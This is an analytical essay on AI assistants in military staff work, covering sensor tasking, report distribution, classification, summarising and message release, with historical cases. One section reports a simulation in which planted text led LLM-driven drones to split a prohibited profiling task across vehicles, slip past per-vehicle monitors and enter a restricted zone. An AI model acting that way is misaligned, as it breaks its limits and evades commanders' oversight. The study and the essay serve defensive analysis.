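The result also depends on rough guesses. If fog reduces the chance of finding the artillery to 0.7, B scores only 5.6, and the drone should have stayed where it was. The break-even point is 0.75, and a staff will rarely know the chance that precisely.

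A more basic problem is that replacing a ranked list with the formula's weighted sum changes what the commander's priorities mean, and the staff may do this without telling the commander. In the process the UK Ministry of Defence describes, the collection manager works down the list in priority order. If the commander ranked A first and the drone could do the job, the drone would go to A.

Neither rule is always better. Strict ranking could waste the drone on a top requirement it has a one-in-twenty chance of meeting, while using the sum can lead the software to drop the top requirement for slightly better odds on a lesser one. But the commander should know which rule the software uses.

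Multiplying by the chance of success also favours places that are easy to see. If the enemy camouflages its tanks well, the chance of finding them falls, and the formula sends the drone elsewhere. *VISTA* (Leiva-Vélez, Claudio Quiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in tracking satellites and debris. A scheduler based only on the immediate value of each observation can neglect objects that are hard to observe, so the estimates of their positions become steadily less accurate.

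Their own formula minimises uncertainty about all the objects over a longer period, plus the cost of operating the sensors. A brigade could do something similar by raising the value of a watch task the longer it goes without a drone. If A gains one point for every hour without a drone, it scores 7.8 after three hours. That is more than B's original 7.2, so the drone would return to the forest road even if the artillery search were still going on. But three hours is a long time to leave the road unwatched, so the battalion might still prefer the firm rule.

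### What a flight gives away

Moving the drone north may also put it within range of air defences. If the enemy shoots it down, the brigade can't use it for any later task, so the formula can greatly understate the potential loss from a single flight. The radio signals a drone uses to transmit video may also help the enemy find it or the soldiers controlling it. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, the commander decides how much risk to accept, and staffs prefer long-range sensors where the threat is high.

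The pattern of flights can also reveal a plan. If drones pass over the southern crossing site five times in one night and over the northern site once, the enemy may guess where the brigade intends to cross. The staff can disguise its interest by flying over both sites equally often. But a scheduler that scores flights only by the information they gather would drop the extra northern flights as a waste of fuel. The staff would have to add the deception flights as fixed tasks or set the scheduler to penalize flight patterns that reveal the plan.

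An adversary may also take reconnaissance as a threat. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 reconnaissance aircraft left Alaska to sample the air near the North Pole for evidence of Soviet nuclear tests. The pilot, Charles Maultsby, was navigating by the stars, but the northern lights obscured them and he strayed over Soviet territory. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters carrying nuclear-armed missiles took off to protect him. Maultsby got back to Alaska, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wrote to President Kennedy the next day that such an intruder could easily be mistaken for a nuclear bomber.

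The immediate cause was a navigation error, which better tasking would not have corrected. But sampling flights were routine, and the Americans let this one go ahead in a week when both sides had forces ready for nuclear war. A scheduling program would have scored the flight the same as in any other week, unless someone had changed the inputs. The UK doctrine note lists escalation among the risks of collection but doesn't explain how to quantify it. It may be better to forbid some flights during a crisis than to guess at their escalation risk.

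### A system that chooses its own sources

Where sensors look also affects what the staff believes, and those beliefs affect where the sensors look next. Suppose ten enemy vehicles a day use each of two roads, and a drone spends 80 percent of its time over the northern road and 20 percent over the southern one. On average it sees eight vehicles a day in the north and two in the south. An assistant that ignores how long the drone watched each road will conclude that the northern one is four times as busy and send the drone there even more often.

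Richard and colleagues imagine a larger version of this problem in a group of warships. An agent maintains the shared picture of ships, submarines and aircraft. It decides where the picture has gaps, then queries the radars, aircraft or allied reports that it expects to fill them. The agent therefore helps decide both what information comes in and whether it is complete. If the agent has wrongly concluded that an area is empty, it may not identify a gap there and so may not check.

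The agent's memory could make such an error last. In the same scenario, the agent passes both observations and its own inferences to the next watch without marking which is which. An incoming officer might see a submarine on the display without knowing that no sensor has detected it for six hours.

Human intelligence staffs also look where they expect to find something, but they write down many of their assumptions, and a colleague with a different theory can ask for a sensor to test it. If an agent manages the whole intelligence picture, staff may have fewer chances to disagree in this way.

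Some remedies are simple. The map can show when a sensor last covered each area, so that officers can tell an empty road from one that nobody has watched. It can also mark inferences differently from sightings. A staff could reserve perhaps a tenth of its drone hours for places where the assistant predicts that drones will find nothing. In most weeks those flights would find little, and a busy commander would be tempted to use the hours elsewhere.

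Sensors also record a lot that nobody asked for. The UK Ministry of Defence warns staffs against discarding this material, because its value may become clear only later. If the brigade has kept the drone's video from its trips between the two roads, an analyst can check the southern road without another flight.

### When permitted tasks add up to a prohibited one

Checking each task separately may not be enough. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric*, Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026) simulated three drones and a ground vehicle on a reconnaissance mission. A language model on each vehicle turned the mission order into tasks, while conventional software did the driving and flying. The order was to watch two sectors, stay out of a restricted zone and not build a complete intelligence profile of one facility without approval.

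During the mission, the planners read misleading text that an adversary had planted in their information. They treated it as guidance and divided the work of profiling the facility among the four vehicles. Each vehicle used an authorised sensor to collect one permitted type of information, but the four types together made up the prohibited profile. The group also exceeded its joint limit on radio transmissions, and one drone entered the restricted zone without authorisation.

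Separate monitors on each vehicle caught none of these three violations, while a monitor that combined reports from the whole mission caught all three, as long as no reports went missing. The transmission limit is the clearest example. In one variant, the four vehicles each sent 300 bytes, below their individual limit of 500, but their total of 1,200 exceeded the group limit of 900. No vehicle could detect the breach from its own traffic.

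Kekatos and colleagues then removed one report or jammed one drone. An ordinary central monitor missed one violation when the report was removed and two when the drone was jammed, and it reported no problem. The researchers' own monitor couldn't confirm those violations either, but it detected that reports were missing and marked the results as unknown. That is much more useful to a commander, who can then wait or send another sensor. The researchers' monitor also raised no false alarms in seven legitimate missions that resembled the prohibited ones.

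The study shows that the problem can occur with real language models, but its detection rates are weak evidence of how well the monitor would work in the field. The researchers designed the simulation and knew the right answers. The monitor could find only combinations that someone had already defined as prohibited, and the main tests assumed that every vehicle reported its actions honestly. In separate tests, some models were more susceptible to the misleading text than others, and the strongest models refused some versions of it but followed others.

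The same thing could happen without an adversary. Four battalions might each request one harmless task near a protected site, and a collection manager who checks each request for authority and duplication could approve them all. A human manager handling all four requests might notice the pattern. If four assistants each approve one, someone has to assign a person or a separate program to review the requests together.

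### Automatic scheduling is old

Someone who runs sensors for a living might find much of this overblown, because computers have long helped schedule sensors and nobody thinks of a scheduling program as a commander. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a US Air Force test of a semi-automatic tool that cut the time needed to process reconnaissance requests by 85 percent on average. The Electronic Systems Center, the Air Force organisation behind the test, closed in 2012, so the tool is at least a decade older than today's language models.

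Such programs can also work at a scale that no staff could manage by hand. Leiva-Vélez and colleagues cite a conventional method that scheduled observations of about 20,000 objects in space with 24 sensors. In their own simulations of a large catalogue of objects, a trained neural network left 97.5 percent less uncertainty after five hours than the best conventional method they tested. The simulations simplified both orbits and measurements, so real telescopes may not show the same gain. Even so, this automation is useful, and requiring an officer to approve every telescope movement would mostly make it worse.

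The objection is right about calculation. If officers have set the priorities, limits and costs, a program that finds the best schedule under those settings is carrying out their decision. Calculating quickly or producing a surprising schedule doesn't make it a commander.

Those older schedulers accept a fixed set of commands and numbers, while a language model can also take free text. Kekatos and colleagues point out that a rule-based planner would have ignored or rejected the misleading text in their simulation because it couldn't interpret it, though they did not test the two types of planner against each other. A language model is useful in this job because it can read reports and messages and work out what they imply for the sensors. It can therefore also write the requirements or estimate their value, which officers used to do.

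Automated sensor scheduling has a long history, but not every task is routine. Moving a telescope from one piece of debris to another usually puts nobody in danger, while the same calculation can endanger a battalion by taking a drone away from it at night.

### Which retasking needs a commander

The UK doctrine note divides tasking by timing. Deliberate tasking happens during normal planning, and ad hoc tasking adds urgent requests to a list the staff has already issued. Dynamic tasking redirects a sensor during a mission, which requires a quick decision by a collection operations manager, often over secure chat. Standing procedures must state how far the manager's authority goes and when to refer a decision to someone more senior.

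A change to sensor tasking is routine if it stays within decisions the commander has already made about priorities, risk and what sensors may collect. Otherwise, it needs a decision by the commander or an officer the commander has authorised to make it. This is a better test of importance than timing, because a minor change such as turning a camera towards a noise is dynamic tasking, while a more serious one such as a spy flight near a hostile border may have been planned for weeks.

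| Change | Kind of decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a camera within its assigned area | Routine | The task and the risk stay the same |
| Replace a drone that is low on fuel | Routine, if the second arrives before the first leaves | The watch continues |
| Photograph a minor target on the way | Routine, if the route and timing stay the same | The main task loses nothing |
| Check a radar detection under a rule agreed beforehand | Routine | The staff has already approved the response |
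| Drop a higher-ranked requirement for a better total score | Command, unless the commander chose that rule | It changes the priorities |
| Remove a watch that a unit relies on | Command | It transfers risk to that unit |
| Fly closer to a border in a crisis | Command | The other side may fear an attack |
| Switch on a radar when the force is hiding its signals | Command | It may reveal the force |
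| Collect on a protected site | Command, with legal advice | Law or policy may forbid it |

Software may not be able to distinguish these cases by the form of a request. Richard and colleagues give an example with units instead of sensors. An agent proposes moving a maintenance unit between two support areas, and also proposes moving the unit that screens the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both proposals reassign one unit, but the second would leave the attacking force without protection at its most vulnerable point. Similarly, a command to move a drone five kilometres looks the same whether or not a battalion depends on the drone.

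Referring a decision to an officer can take longer than a target stays in view. If a missile launcher is visible for four minutes and approval takes six, the staff will miss it. Armies already have a partial solution, which UK doctrine calls a contract. Before the mission, they agree how sensors and units will respond to an event. For example, a radar aircraft might warn a protected force of anything approaching within five kilometres, and a drone would then investigate. People make the decision in advance, and software could carry it out in seconds. A contract covers only events that someone foresaw, so other events still have to go through a slower approval process.

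The move from A to B in the drone example could be either kind of decision. UK doctrine allows staffs to give a sensor extra tasks, without guarantee, that it does only when its main task permits. If the brigade had offered the battalion the watch on those terms, sending the drone north would be routine. If the battalion had moved its scouts because the brigade promised the watch, an officer should decide, and someone should warn the battalion before the drone leaves. The flight is the same either way, so the assistant can apply the right permission level only if someone has recorded which units depend on each watch.

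## Deciding who receives which intelligence

Suppose the brigade's drone flies to the ford upstream, and an analyst writes a short report on what it saw. The water looks about a metre deep and the far bank looks firm enough for tanks, but trees hide the track beyond the bank and the river is still rising. The report helps only if it reaches the people planning the crossing before they choose a site. An assistant that sorts, shortens or forwards reports can determine whether that happens, sometimes by not sending the report.

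### From the analyst to the reader

Somebody first has to decide how secret the report is. In the United States, designated officials make original classification decisions, such as that the range of a drone's camera is secret. Under *32 C.F.R. Part 2001*, the federal regulation on classified information, these officials need not write down the expected damage to national security when they classify something, but they must be able to describe it if someone challenges the decision. The analyst then applies the officials' decisions to the new report, which is called derivative classification.

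The report also needs a precedence, which sets how urgently the communications system handles it, and a distribution list. The list includes action addressees, who must act on the report, and information addressees, who only need to know about it. Staff often summarise the report for readers who don't have time to read it all. Sharing it with allies requires separate permission, and the U.S. Army's foreign disclosure office controls who may grant that permission for the Army's classified information.

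| Step | Decision | What an assistant could do to the ford report |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | How secret it is | Mark it so high that the engineers can't open it |
| Precedence | How fast it travels | Mark it routine, so that it arrives after the planning meeting |
| Distribution | Who must act and who only needs to know | Send it to the intelligence staff and leave out the engineers |
| Summary | What busy readers see | Drop the rising water |
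| Release | Which allies may have it | Hold it until an allied bridging company has driven to the wrong site |

### USS Liberty, June 1967

Headquarters lost messages in these ways long before they had AI. When war broke out between Israel and Egypt on 5 June 1967, USS Liberty, an American intelligence-gathering ship, was on its way to the eastern Mediterranean. Its orders let it come within 12.5 nautical miles of Egypt's coast and 6.5 of Israel's. On the afternoon of 7 June the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officers, decided to move it further out. Israeli aircraft attacked the ship at 12:10 Greenwich time the next day, torpedo boats followed, and 34 of the crew died.

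In 1971, a House subcommittee traced five messages about the move. The National Security Agency (NSA) reprinted the findings as *Remember the Liberty*. All times are Greenwich time.

| Message | What went wrong | Where the ship's copy was at 12:10 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint Chiefs, 22:30 on 7 June: stay 20 miles from Egypt and 15 from Israel | The Pentagon's communications station held it for more than 14 hours | Still at the Pentagon |
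| Joint Chiefs, 01:10 on 8 June: stay 100 miles from both | A clerk's wrong routing code sent it to the Philippines. Staff there corrected it, but the Pentagon station then misread the code | In a file at the NSA |
| Naval headquarters for Europe, 04:55: passes the order to the Sixth Fleet | The headquarters did not send it to the ship | No copy existed |
| European Command, 06:25: passes on the same order | A relay station in Germany lost one copy, and the other moved slowly between stations | On its way |
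| Sixth Fleet, 09:17: orders the ship to move | It waited over an hour on the flagship, and then a station at Asmara, in East Africa, sent it to Greece by mistake | At Asmara or on its way to Greece |

Telephone and radio were faster routes. The Joint Chiefs' staff telephoned the naval headquarters at 23:50 on 7 June, more than twelve hours before the attack. Officers there prepared an order for the fleet but held it until the Joint Chiefs' instruction arrived in writing. The fleet's commander could have spoken to the ship by radio but used the ordinary message system.

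The Joint Chiefs' messages also listed the Liberty only as an information addressee, although it was the ship that had to move. The Pentagon station sent European Command its action copy of the 01:10 message at 02:11 but did not send the ship's copy until 03:50. Handling action copies first is a sensible rule that an assistant might well learn from past traffic, but in this case it delayed the message to the people in danger.

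The Naval History and Heritage Command's *Attack on USS Liberty (AGTR-5)* adds that just before the attack, the ship received an instruction to act on an earlier message from the Joint Chiefs, which had never reached it. According to the House findings, none of the five messages had reached the ship by noon. On either account, the crew did not have the order. An assistant could cause the same problem by sending an engineer a link to a report the engineer has no permission to open.

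People made all these mistakes, and software could have prevented some of them. A program that compared each routing code with a current list of ships would probably have caught the detour to the Philippines. The case is therefore as much a reason to automate distribution as a reason to be careful about doing so.

### An omission gives nobody anything to approve

An approval gate is triggered when an assistant requests permission to act. If the assistant leaves the engineers off the distribution list for the ford report, it makes no request to send them anything, so the gate isn't triggered. The engineers' screen looks normal without the report. A long delay has the same effect, because nothing marks a report at the bottom of a queue as late.

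Recipients may also have good reasons to expect silence. The Liberty had warned that its position reports might be late, because it had to suspend collection whenever it transmitted. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Report of the JCS Fact Finding Team* (1967) concluded that this warning seemed to have "lulled all echelons" into accepting missing reports.

One remedy is to read a sample of what the assistant didn't forward, but sampling is poor at finding rare mistakes. Suppose the assistant sets aside 2,000 reports a day, and an officer reads 60 of them at random and finds nothing important. At 95 percent confidence, the pile could still contain almost 100 important reports. To bring that number below ten, the officer would have to read more than 500 and still find nothing important.

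It is simpler to take some decisions away from the assistant. Ordinary code could send the engineers every report that mentions a crossing site, regardless of the language model's output. Software could also warn the sender if nobody on the action list has opened an urgent report within twenty minutes. That wouldn't work for a unit keeping radio silence, so someone would still have to check with it another way.

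### Maven's disclosure feature

Releasing intelligence to allies is usually slow, and Maven has a feature called Machine-Assisted Disclosure to speed it up. According to unpublished Palantir documentation quoted by CSIS, the feature tracks disclosure policy, processes requests and has a policy library that runs on a language model. It also handles "auto-disseminating releasable products to partner networks", so the software can send intelligence out of American systems as well as look up the rules for releasing it.

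The documentation that CSIS quotes doesn't identify who decides that a product is releasable, and the description fits several arrangements. A disclosure officer might approve each product and leave only the delivery to the software. The officer might instead approve a rule, such as releasing all reports on river levels to two named allies, and let the software apply it. Or a language model might read the policy and judge each product itself. In that last case, no person would have decided to release the ford report, although someone would have switched the feature on.

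Alliances further complicate decisions about who receives which intelligence. Richard and colleagues imagine a coalition in which each country's agents pass summaries to a shared agent. When another country's system joins, it brings its own classification rules and chain of authority. Technicians may treat the new connection as routine, but it changes who receives whose intelligence without any national authority having agreed.

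### The classification pilot

On 5 October 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot of AI-managed classification (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). The pilot will use the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools from the Air Force, and a small-scale deployment is due within six months. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported in late November that the rollout was under way.

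ACME is meant for operations as well as archives. IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI* describes an August notice in which the Air Force sought an AI-assisted capability to support command and control, because manual classification keeps the military from sharing data fast enough. Five weeks before Feinberg's memo, the Air Force was still asking companies whether their technology was mature.

The Air Force's top civilian official will run the pilot, but it is less clear who will decide how secret a given piece of information is. According to the memo, if the pilot succeeds, ACME would become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for all of the department's original classification decisions. That phrase could mean that ACME would store officials' decisions, leaving them in charge, or that it would generate the decisions and replace those officials. The regulation requires an official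 to be able to describe the damage, which would be difficult for one who accepted ACME's suggestion without knowing the reason for it.

The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Transforming the Security Classification System* proposed a clearer division of labour. In that design, a tool suggests a classification level as an official writes a document, and if the official disagrees, security specialists and classification authorities decide. The weakness is that when the tool is wrong and a hurried official accepts its suggestion, nobody refers the document to them.

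In *Artificial Intelligence for Derivative Security Classification* (2025), Gelbard and Hamilton of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory measured how well several models did this job on declassified government documents. The model best at finding Top Secret documents identified a little over 70 percent of them. Top Secret was the highest level tested, so the documents it missed, just under 30 percent, would have received too little protection.

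That figure shouldn't be applied to ACME. Gelbard and Hamilton had little training data, some of it badly scanned, and they doubted some of the human labels they used to score the models. Their best model was also far smaller than current language models. The Pentagon did not immediately tell DefenseScoop which models the pilot would use.

Josh Wallin, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, told DefenseScoop that he saw real benefits in having AI classify information. People often misclassify documents too, and excessive secrecy keeps information from allies who need it. In many cases, he said, most of the information isn't sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. He worried more about how quickly AI could misclassify the rest, and about adversaries piecing together a secret from many individually harmless releases.

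### Summaries that lose the qualification

A model asked to shorten the ford report to one line might produce "Ford about a metre deep, far bank firm enough for tanks". Both statements come from the report, but the line omits the hidden track and the rising river, so it reads as a recommendation to use the ford. Qualifications are easy to lose because they often come at the end of a sentence and look less important than the finding they limit.

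The loss grows when one summary is based on another. In one scenario from Richard and colleagues, agents at strategic, operational and tactical headquarters exchange summaries in ordinary language instead of structured data. Suppose each summary keeps 90 percent of the qualifications in its source. After three rounds, about 73 percent would remain (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), and the senior commander would have no way to tell which were missing.

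The 90 percent is only an assumption. The one performance figure that CSIS cites for Maven's language models is an official's estimate of how much they speed up targeting, which doesn't measure what their summaries leave out. A headquarters could measure this itself with fairly little effort. Officers would mark every qualification in a hundred old reports that could have changed a decision, have the assistant summarise the reports, and count how many of the marked qualifications appear in the summaries. They should also have a staff officer with ten minutes to spare summarise the same reports, since people leave out qualifications too.

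Each report could have separate fields for the time of the observation and for what the analyst could not see. Ordinary software can copy those fields unchanged into every summary, which would protect these details better than an instruction to be careful. Analysts would have to spend time filling in the fields, however, and readers would soon learn to skip a long list of routine caveats.

### When the next watch can't tell a sighting from a guess

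If an agent hands its inferences to the next watch without marking them as inferences, as in the example of the warships, a single guess can look like two pieces of evidence. Say the drone films six enemy trucks at 14:00, and the assistant infers from their shape that they carry bridging equipment. By evening the map shows an enemy bridging unit. Overnight, the assistant uses that entry to support a forecast that the enemy will cross the river. The morning watch then sees two apparently separate signs of a crossing, though both rest on the same six trucks.

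Richard and colleagues point out that this can go wrong without any change to the software. What the agent has stored now affects its behaviour, but the version number stays the same, so nothing prompts a new test. Wiping the memory at each handover would restore the system that the testers examined, but the watch officers would lose the continuity they wanted from it.

The scenario is imaginary, but in 1967 people made a similar error with the Liberty. Commands received the ship's planned route, and when its daily position reports didn't arrive, they assumed it was following the plan. A report on 7 June showed it was about a day further along than they had assumed.

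The US agency that analyses satellite imagery labels every AI-generated product "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) so that commanders know no human has touched it, according to its director (Freedberg, 2025). The label helps with a whole image, but each inference on a map also needs a link to its evidence. Such a link would show the morning watch that both signs came from the same six trucks. The staff could also have inferences expire after a few hours unless a new observation supports them.

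### Why headquarters filter anyway

No staff can read all the intelligence it receives. CSIS describes drones in Iraq and Afghanistan that sometimes filmed around the clock while nobody watched the footage. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, said in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images. Colonel Arnel David, who directs NATO's Maven programme, described the problem as "drowning with data" in a speech quoted in AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026).

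Staff without an assistant also leave reports out, because of exhaustion, habit or the order in which messages arrive. An assistant can apply the same rule at 03:00 as at noon and keep a list of what it set aside, which is a strong reason to use one. The important comparison is between the reports people miss with an assistant and those they miss without one, and a headquarters can make it only if it keeps the list.

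### What each mistake costs

A filter can make three costly kinds of mistake:

| Mistake | In the river example | Who is likely to notice | Can anyone repair it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alert | The engineers read about a ford they have already ruled out | The reader, at once | Yes, apart from the lost minutes |
| Missed report | Tanks reach the ford after the water has risen | Perhaps nobody until they arrive | Only if somebody finds the report in time |
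| Wrongful disclosure | An ally receives video that reveals how well the drone sees at night | The ally, or nobody | No, since people can't forget what they have seen |

For the first two, there is a simple rule. If *p* is the chance that a report matters to a reader, *M* the cost of missing it and *F* the cost of a false alert, the assistant should send it when

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

If missing a report that matters is 99 times as bad as sending a needless alert, and every needless alert does equal harm, the assistant should send any report with more than a 1 percent chance of mattering. But each needless alert does more harm when the reader has less time left. An officer who receives 300 reports in a day would need ten hours to read them at two minutes each, and the ford report might be the 290th. The assistant should rank reports and consider how much time the reader has.

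Marking more messages urgent doesn't solve the problem of delays. On 6 June 1967, naval headquarters told the Liberty to raise its position reports to "immediate", the second-highest of four levels, because so much "priority" traffic was delaying them. When the fleet's order to the ship reached the flagship's message room two days later, seven immediate messages and one at the highest level, "flash", were already waiting.

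Disclosure needs a stricter rule because nobody can undo it, and because automation can produce many mistakes even at a low error rate. A disclosure officer who releases 50 products a week and is right 99.5 percent of the time makes about one mistake a month. Software with the same accuracy that releases 1,000 products a week makes about five mistakes a week. But it also gives allies 950 more products each week, some of which could save lives, so refusing to automate could also do harm.

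For the ford report, the staff can avoid most of this trade-off. An assistant could draft a two-sentence version for the allied bridging company that gives the depth of the water and leaves out the drone. A disclosure officer could check it in under a minute, and should make sure it still mentions that the river is rising.

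## Who may send a military message

The two-sentence version of the ford report still has to go out in the brigade's name, so somebody must be entitled to send it. Armed forces have long divided this work between a drafter, who writes the message, and a releaser, who authorises its transmission. A command assistant can draft a message in seconds. If it can also send messages, they will go out without a releaser's authorisation unless somebody builds that step into the software.

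### What a releaser certifies

Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States share a set of rules for military messages, the Combined Communications-Electronics Board's *Communications Instructions, General* (2010). The 2004 edition, *ACP 121 (G)*, defines the roles. The originator is the command on whose authority a message is sent, the drafter writes it, and the releasing officer authorises its transmission in the originator's name. *Draft, Review and Release*, a paper by Isode, which sells military messaging software, describes the same division of roles in the 2010 edition. A formal message from a brigade to a battalion therefore comes from the brigade as a command rather than from an individual captain.

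The 2004 edition gives the releasing officer eight duties. The officer decides whether the message is necessary, checks its type and addressees, and makes sure the drafter has used the right form and followed the rules on wording. The officer also sets the classification and precedence, signs the message and passes it on for transmission. The message text "must state exactly what is meant and must not be vague or ambiguous".

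The Department of the Army's *Record Communications and the Privacy Communications System* (1990), an old US regulation with unusually detailed procedures, describes the releaser's job as a final administrative review. The releaser confirms that the message fits the commander's policies and that the drafter has consulted the right staff sections. The listed duties do not include checking the facts, so the content is presumably left to the drafter and those sections. The releaser's signature certifies that the message is the brigade's, and certifies its truth only indirectly.

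That is reasonable when the drafter is an engineer who has looked at the bridge. If an assistant wrote the draft and no section checked it, the releaser could carry out every listed duty and still send an unverified message.

Commanders can delegate the authority to release messages. In the US Navy, according to the training text *Originator, Drafter, Releasing Officer*, the commanding officer usually releases messages but may delegate this authority. Under the 1990 Army regulation, delegation depended on a message's precedence. At commands in the continental United States, only commanders, their deputies, chiefs of staff and people they had authorised in writing could release a Flash message. Heads of staff sections could release a Priority message, which ranks two levels below Flash. Commanders could delegate the release of Routine messages further down, provided they limited the subjects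 and reviewed the messages after transmission.

The record used to be a paper form with the drafter's name in one box and the releaser's signature in another. The Army's communications centres did not verify signatures, so commanders had to control who signed. Formal messages now travel over computer networks. NATO's *Military Message Handling System (MMHS)* (2006) specifies the services that these networks must provide, and *Registration of Military Message Handling System (MMHS) Header Fields* (Melnikov and Lunt, 2012) adapts those services for ordinary email.

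*Message Authorizing Email Header Field* (Melnikov, 2016), a later proposal, brings drafting and release into email as well. The mail server can redirect a draft to the people entitled to approve it. When one of them approves, their software adds their address to a special field and can add a digital signature. The organisation's outgoing server checks the field and any signatures before the message leaves. A dishonest sender could type any address into the field, so the check depends mainly on the signature. If an approver edits the text so that an earlier signature no longer matches, the approver becomes the drafter and has to sign again.

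### Where writing is sending

Much of a headquarters' traffic no longer goes through a separate release step. In a chat room, the person who types a line also sends it, and everyone in the room receives it almost at once. Nobody else decides whether the line is necessary or who should read it. In a shared document, readers can see a sentence while its author is still changing it. The nearest thing to release is the decision to give people access, which someone may have made weeks earlier.

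As early as 1990, the Department of the Army wanted email sent on an organisation's behalf to follow the commander's delegation of signature authority. But an ordinary mail program lets whoever writes a message send it, so the rule depends on the writer remembering it.

These informal channels work partly because the people in them know one another. A battalion officer who reads "go south" in the chat can usually tell whether it is an instruction from the operations officer or a planner thinking aloud, and can ask if it isn't clear. An assistant in the same chat writes in much the same style whether it is giving an instruction or suggesting an idea. Staffs often redirect drones over secure chat, so a line there can have as much effect as a formal message.

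### Nimitz's question to Halsey

In October 1944, American Admiral William Halsey received a message in the middle of a battle with three words that no releaser had meant to send. His Third Fleet was covering the landings at Leyte in the Philippines. On 24 October, Halsey had signalled that a group of battleships and other ships "will be formed as Task Force 34" to fight the Japanese fleet if it came through San Bernardino Strait.

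Halsey meant this as a plan. Admiral Chester Nimitz, his superior in Hawaii, and Vice Admiral Thomas Kinkaid, who commanded the ships supporting the landings, took it to mean that the force already existed. Halsey explained by short-range radio that it would form only on his order, but neither man could hear that message. He then took the battleships north after a group of Japanese carriers, which turned out to be a decoy.

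The next morning a Japanese force came through the unguarded strait and attacked Kinkaid's small escort carriers. Nimitz approved a message asking Halsey where Task Force 34 was. According to E. B. Potter's biography *Nimitz* (1976), the clerk who took it down heard emphasis in a staff officer's voice and wrote "where is, repeat, where is". Another clerk encrypted the message and added padding, meaningless phrases at both ends that made the code harder to break. The radio room on Halsey's flagship removed the padding at the start but left the closing phrase, "the world wonders", because it read like part of the question.

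Halsey took the message as a public rebuke, since copies had gone to Kinkaid and to Admiral Ernest King, the head of the Navy. He threw his cap on the deck. About an hour later, when the battleships were some forty miles from the remaining Japanese ships in the north, he turned them south. They were too late to help Kinkaid, because the Japanese force attacking him had broken off before Halsey read the message. That force escaped through the strait that night.

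The case is good evidence that small additions can change a message's effect. Nimitz approved a question, and two clerks without release authority made it sound like an insult. *ACP 121 (G)* allows a drafter to repeat a word to prevent errors but not for emphasis. A digital signature would reveal the padding, because verification fails if anyone adds words after the releaser signs. The equivalent risk today is an assistant that polishes, shortens or translates a message after an officer has approved it.

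The case is weaker evidence about why the fleet turned south, because Kinkaid had been calling for help all morning and Halsey might have turned anyway. It also does not show what happens when the same person drafts and releases a message, since Nimitz had authorised the question. Halsey's signal of the day before arguably did more harm, and no clerk had altered it. He sent it on his own authority, in words that could describe a plan or a fact, and two admirals relied on the wrong reading. A releaser who already knows what a message means is less likely to notice that others could read it differently.

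### Four ways to connect an assistant

The old definitions assume that drafters and releasers are people. An assistant can fit around them in several ways:

| What the assistant does | Who the releaser is | What the recipient can know about authorship |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts only | The officer who sends the message | Which headquarters sent it, but not that software wrote it, unless a label states this |
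| Drafts and queues messages for approval | The officer who approves each one | The same, with no sign of how long the officer spent on it |
| Sends standard messages under standing authority | In effect, the officer who approved that type of message beforehand | That it is automatic, if the format or the sender's address makes this clear |
| Sends freely under an officer's account | Nobody | Only the officer's name, which wrongly suggests that the officer wrote or approved it |

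Letting an assistant queue messages, rather than only draft them, changes what the releaser does. An officer who copies a draft into a message form has to fill in the addressees, classification and precedence. When the assistant queues the message, it has already chosen these, and the officer sees a finished message with a button to release it. For several of the releaser's eight duties, the officer then checks the assistant's choices instead of making them.

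Isode's software places the draft inside an outer message. The releaser sees the draft exactly as the recipients will, and the outer message carries notes for the releaser alone. An assistant could put its sources and calculations in those notes. The officer who approved the warning order with the wrong departure time would then have seen "30 km at 24 km/h" there, and the order itself would have been no longer.

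Standing authority is harder to fit into the rules. Commanders delegate release to people by rank and position, and an assistant has neither, so it makes more sense to treat the officer who approved the arrangement as having released the messages in advance. That works for an hourly report of the river's depth, where the officer has fixed the wording and the addressees and only the number changes, but not for free text, because the officer would be releasing sentences nobody had read.

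Giving an assistant free use of an officer's account does the most damage to the record. If a battalion receives "cross at the southern site" from the operations officer's address, it can't tell from the message whether the officer knows about the change, and an investigator won't be able to tell from the log later. Even if the officer agreed to let the assistant use the account, the battalion is in much the same position as if someone had forged the message.

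### How many drafts one officer can check

Suppose one officer is on duty for eight hours, or 480 minutes, while an assistant produces 240 drafts.

480 ÷ 240 = 2 minutes for each draft

A proper check might take five minutes, long enough to open the source reports and compare the times, places and addressees.

480 ÷ 5 = 96 drafts

96 ÷ 240 = 40 percent

The other 144 drafts either wait or go out unchecked. Checking every draft would take 1,200 minutes, enough to fill the shifts of two and a half officers working without breaks.

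The queue becomes a problem long before the end of the day. If a draft arrives every two minutes, ten have arrived after 20 minutes and the officer has checked four. The next draft joins six others and will wait half an hour. That wait alone equals the Army's 1990 target for getting an Immediate message from one communications centre to another.

The officer could instead give every draft two minutes. Suppose 12 of the 240 drafts contain a serious error and a five-minute check finds 90 percent of errors. Checking 96 drafts at random and releasing the rest unread would catch about four of the 12 (12 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 4.3). A two-minute check that finds half of the errors would catch six. The shorter check catches more errors as long as it finds more than 36 percent of them.

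Hurried checks catch some kinds of error better than others. In two minutes, someone can notice a missing addressee but probably can't find out that the bridge in the message has a cracked pier.

### Approval fatigue

The arithmetic holds only if the officer checks the last draft as carefully as the first. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, warn of "approval fatigue", in which people see so many requests that they approve them by reflex. They treat it as a known design problem and do not measure it.

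Richard and colleagues come closer to military command, but they don't measure it either. They argue that an operator's presence doesn't prove oversight. When agents hand work to one another, the operator has more to supervise and less time before a failure has consequences. Their review covered 240 documented testing practices but did not examine whether people can supervise agents effectively, because that requires experiments on people, which fell outside their material.

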